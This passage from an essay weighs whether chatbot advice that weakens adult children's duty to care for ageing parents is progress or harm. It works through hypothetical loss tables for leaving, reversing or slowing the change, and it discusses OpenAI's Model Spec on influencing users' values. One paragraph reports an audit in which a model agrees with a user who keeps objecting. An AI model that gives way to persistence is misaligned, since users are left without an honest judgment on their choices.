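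A rough calculation shows how much the supply of care could matter. Suppose that each adult child who gives up caring gains 2 units of well-being, that a parent who finds decent care elsewhere loses 0.5, and that a parent who finds none loses 6. With one carer per parent, and a share $p$ of parents finding care, the change in total well-being per family is

$$2 - 0.5p - 6(1-p) = 5.5p - 4$$

This is positive if more than about 73% of the parents find care. The same norm change could therefore be progress in a city with good care homes and regress in a village with none. A weaker duty might also reduce the stigma of care homes, making a place in one easier to accept.

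The audit does bear on how people come to accept the norm. A user who objects until the model agrees with him learns that persistence works, but he doesn't learn whether he was right. Advice that puts money first may also leave out reasons that would have changed his mind. But nobody has shown that people adopt a weaker duty in this way. If most of them kept their new view after hearing the best case for the old one, preferably from their own parents, the way they reached it would look much more legitimate.

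But asking parents isn't always enough. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of whether models favour individualist or collectivist values, includes a dilemma about an eldest child with a great career opportunity abroad. The parents say they will be fine, but the child can see they are struggling. A model that raised only the parents' stated wishes would advise the child to go.

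The most likely victims are parents who relied on the old duty and daughters who take over from their brothers. Liu and colleagues found that rural people were more likely than urban people to expect care from their children, and that this gap grew with age. So the losses could fall mainly on old people in the countryside. This assumes that their children would otherwise have looked after them. If a son had already settled in a distant city and would never have come back, his parents lost nothing when a chatbot told him he needn't return.

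### Where reasonable judges part

People who agree on most answers can still reach opposite verdicts. In each row of this table, two judges disagree about only one step.

| Step | One judge | The other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Without AI, the share would be 60%, so AI weakened a duty that parents need. **Harm** | The share would have fallen to 55% anyway. **Neither** |
| Baseline | The right comparison is a world without chatbots, where the share is 60%. **Harm** | The right comparison is a world without this one model, where the share is 56%, and 1 point is too little to matter. **Neither** |
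| Moral criterion | The parents' need for company matters more than the carers' freedom. **Harm** | The carers' freedom and health matter more. **Progress** |
| Route | The weaker duty makes life better, and any moral improvement is progress. **Progress** | It makes life better, but people adopted it without using or improving their moral capacities. **Neither** |
| Victim | The advice cost Rosa her place in her son's home. **Harm** | She is no worse off, because a rival chatbot would have given the same advice. **Neither** |

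Two judges who reach different verdicts can find the step that divides them by going through the questions in order. Wherever their answers differ, they can ask whether swapping answers would change either verdict. Suppose one thinks AI lowered the share by 5 points and the other thinks it was 3. If both would keep their verdicts after swapping figures, a better survey won't settle the argument, and they should move on to the next question.

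What the judges should do next depends on the step where they disagree. If they disagree about the facts, better data could help them agree. If they disagree about the baseline, both may be right, because one is assessing chatbots in general and the other a single company. A disagreement about the moral criterion could persist however much evidence there is, although judges often find that they were imagining different circumstances, such as a parent with good care and a parent with none. The two judges who disagree about the route might both want to keep the new norm and make sure that people hear the reasons for and against it.

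### Acting before the dispute is over

A developer or government may have to act while these disputes continue, and leaving the change alone is also a decision. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the change matters morally and, if it does, five-to-three odds that it is for the better. The change is then 50% likely to be progress, 30% likely to be harmful and 20% likely to be neutral. The table adds hypothetical losses for three possible responses.

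| Response | Loss if harmful (30%) | Loss if progress (50%) | Loss if neutral (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Reverse it | 0 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Slow and monitor it | 45 | 5 | 5 | 17 |

Slowing and monitoring the change has a loss of 5 in every case, plus 40 if the change is harmful, because some damage happens before anyone detects it. This option has the lowest expected loss even though the change is more likely to be progress than harmful.

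With a probability $h$ of harm and $p$ of progress, the expected losses are $100h$ for leaving the change alone, $80p$ for reversing it and $5 + 40h$ for slowing it. Other odds can favour any of the three responses:

| Harmful | Progress | Neutral | Leave it alone | Reverse it | Slow and monitor it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 20% | 5 | 60 | 7 |
| 45% | 35% | 20% | 45 | 28 | 23 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 60 | 16 | 29 |
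| 30% | 10% | 60% | 30 | 8 | 17 |

If the chance of a neutral change stays at 20%, slowing is best when the chance of harm is between about 8% and 49%. An analyst whose estimate falls anywhere in that range can choose without refining it.

The last row looks wrong because reversing a change that is probably neutral comes out best. This happens because the example assigns no loss to reversing a neutral change. In practice, a reversal would take effort and upset people's plans again. If this added a loss of 10 whatever the change turned out to be, the expected loss from reversing in that row would be 18, slightly more than from slowing.

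The example may also understate the harm of slowing the change. If the weaker duty is progress, every year of delay keeps some carers in a role that harms them. With the original odds, slowing is no longer better than leaving the change alone if that delay adds more than 26 to the 5 already counted.

Slowing the change could mean having a model give the reasons for and against the duty before it suggests anything. The other feasible policy in the invented country would take the share to 66%, past the 60% expected without AI, so it would push the norm in the opposite direction rather than slow the change.

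#### Reversibility and the burden of proof

The case for slowing depends on being able to undo the damage. The example assumes that a harmful change causes a loss of 100 units without monitoring and 40 with it. If families have already sold the homes where their parents would have lived, or parents have reached old age without savings, a warning may come too late. With the original odds, monitoring is worth doing only if it prevents at least 17 of the 100 units.

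Somebody also has to act on the results. If nobody does, the loss from a harmful change is 105 instead of 45, and the expected loss rises to 35, which is worse than never monitoring. The analyst should therefore decide in advance what would trigger a reversal, such as a certain rise in the number of old people with no carer.

Reversals can be hard to undo too. A developer can change its model's advice in a day, but people's expectations of each other may take years to change. If the developer restores the old duty and then discovers that the weaker one was better, carers can't recover the years they spent meeting the old one.

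A burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, and it makes more sense to match it to the response than to use the same one for every response. A modest chance of harm is enough to justify monitoring, but a reversal needs much stronger evidence. One common rule would leave a change alone unless someone shows that it is probably harmful. In the example, that rule would prevent monitoring at a 30% chance of harm, even though monitoring would almost halve the expected loss. The opposite rule, reversing any change that nobody has shown to be safe, does even worse at those odds.

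The party that can gather evidence most cheaply should also do more of the gathering. A developer can test different styles of advice on randomly chosen users, while a pensioners' charity can't. With the original odds, a study that revealed the truth in time would prevent the remaining expected loss of 17, so it would be worth running if it cost less than that. Most studies would only reduce the uncertainty, so they would be worth less.

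These results depend on the losses as well as the odds, and the losses are partly moral judgments. Someone who thinks abandoning parents is far worse than overworking their children would put the 100 higher and the 80 lower. The calculation shows whether that disagreement affects the choice, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

### OpenAI's rules on influencing values

Developers are in the best position to slow a shift in advice, so their promises matter. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, requires the assistant never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own (OpenAI, 2025). On moral questions, the assistant should generally present the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should clearly condemn violations of fundamental rights, such as slavery. OpenAI wrote that the assistant's goal is "to assist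 humanity, not to shape it". It also wrote that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is not neutral, because doing so implicitly endorses the status quo.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives as one reason that the company would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society. The post also acknowledges that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the rules.

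OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the rules on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency and showing care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and reports that models should now follow relevant social norms by default. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

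Eldercare is a hard case because a model that follows relevant social norms has to decide whether the relevant norm is the one Rosa grew up with or the one her son's friends now accept. If it follows whatever most people currently believe, it will tend to slow any change, good or bad.

Respect for agency raises a similar difficulty. In one of the 2025 examples, a user seems to wonder whether a change in feelings means a relationship is over. OpenAI approves of an answer that helps the user think about when the feelings changed, and disapproves of one that simply says yes. A model that treated Daniel the same way would ask him what he thinks he owes his mother. That question respects his judgment, but it also suggests that the duty is a matter of personal choice. Many millions of such answers could weaken the norm even if every one followed the rules and no model had an agenda.

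### Common mistakes and their signs

Some mistakes recur in arguments about norm shifts, and most of them have signs that an outsider can check.

- Some critics treat the past as the standard. They quote the full 15-point fall since before chatbots, and their case would collapse if the survey had started in a different year. "The past" may not even have held the view they attribute to it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people born around the 1940s were more likely than younger people to give the main responsibility for eldercare to the government or to old people themselves.
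- Others treat familiar values as progress. They describe a country as "catching up" when its norms come to resemble their own, but can't name anyone whom the old norm hurt or the new one helps. A fair test is to ask what they would say if their own country moved the other way for the same reasons.
- Some people infer harm from their dislike of the cause. They condemn a weaker care duty when it comes from a chatbot but would accept it from a television drama or a pension reform. The source can matter, particularly if it hid its influence, but then the complaint is about the route and they should make it separately.
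- Developers may infer harmlessness from an absence of complaints. Their evidence consists of satisfaction ratings and support requests, which come from users. Daniel might rate the advice highly, while Rosa has never opened the app. Parents may also keep quiet because they are ashamed to live in a care home, or because they don't know that a chatbot had any part in the decision.
- Researchers and journalists can mistake advice for its effects. Every piece of evidence they cite concerns what a model wrote, and none concerns what people did, believed or expected of each other afterwards. Anyone who cited the Chinese eldercare experiment as proof that AI is eroding filial piety would be making this mistake.
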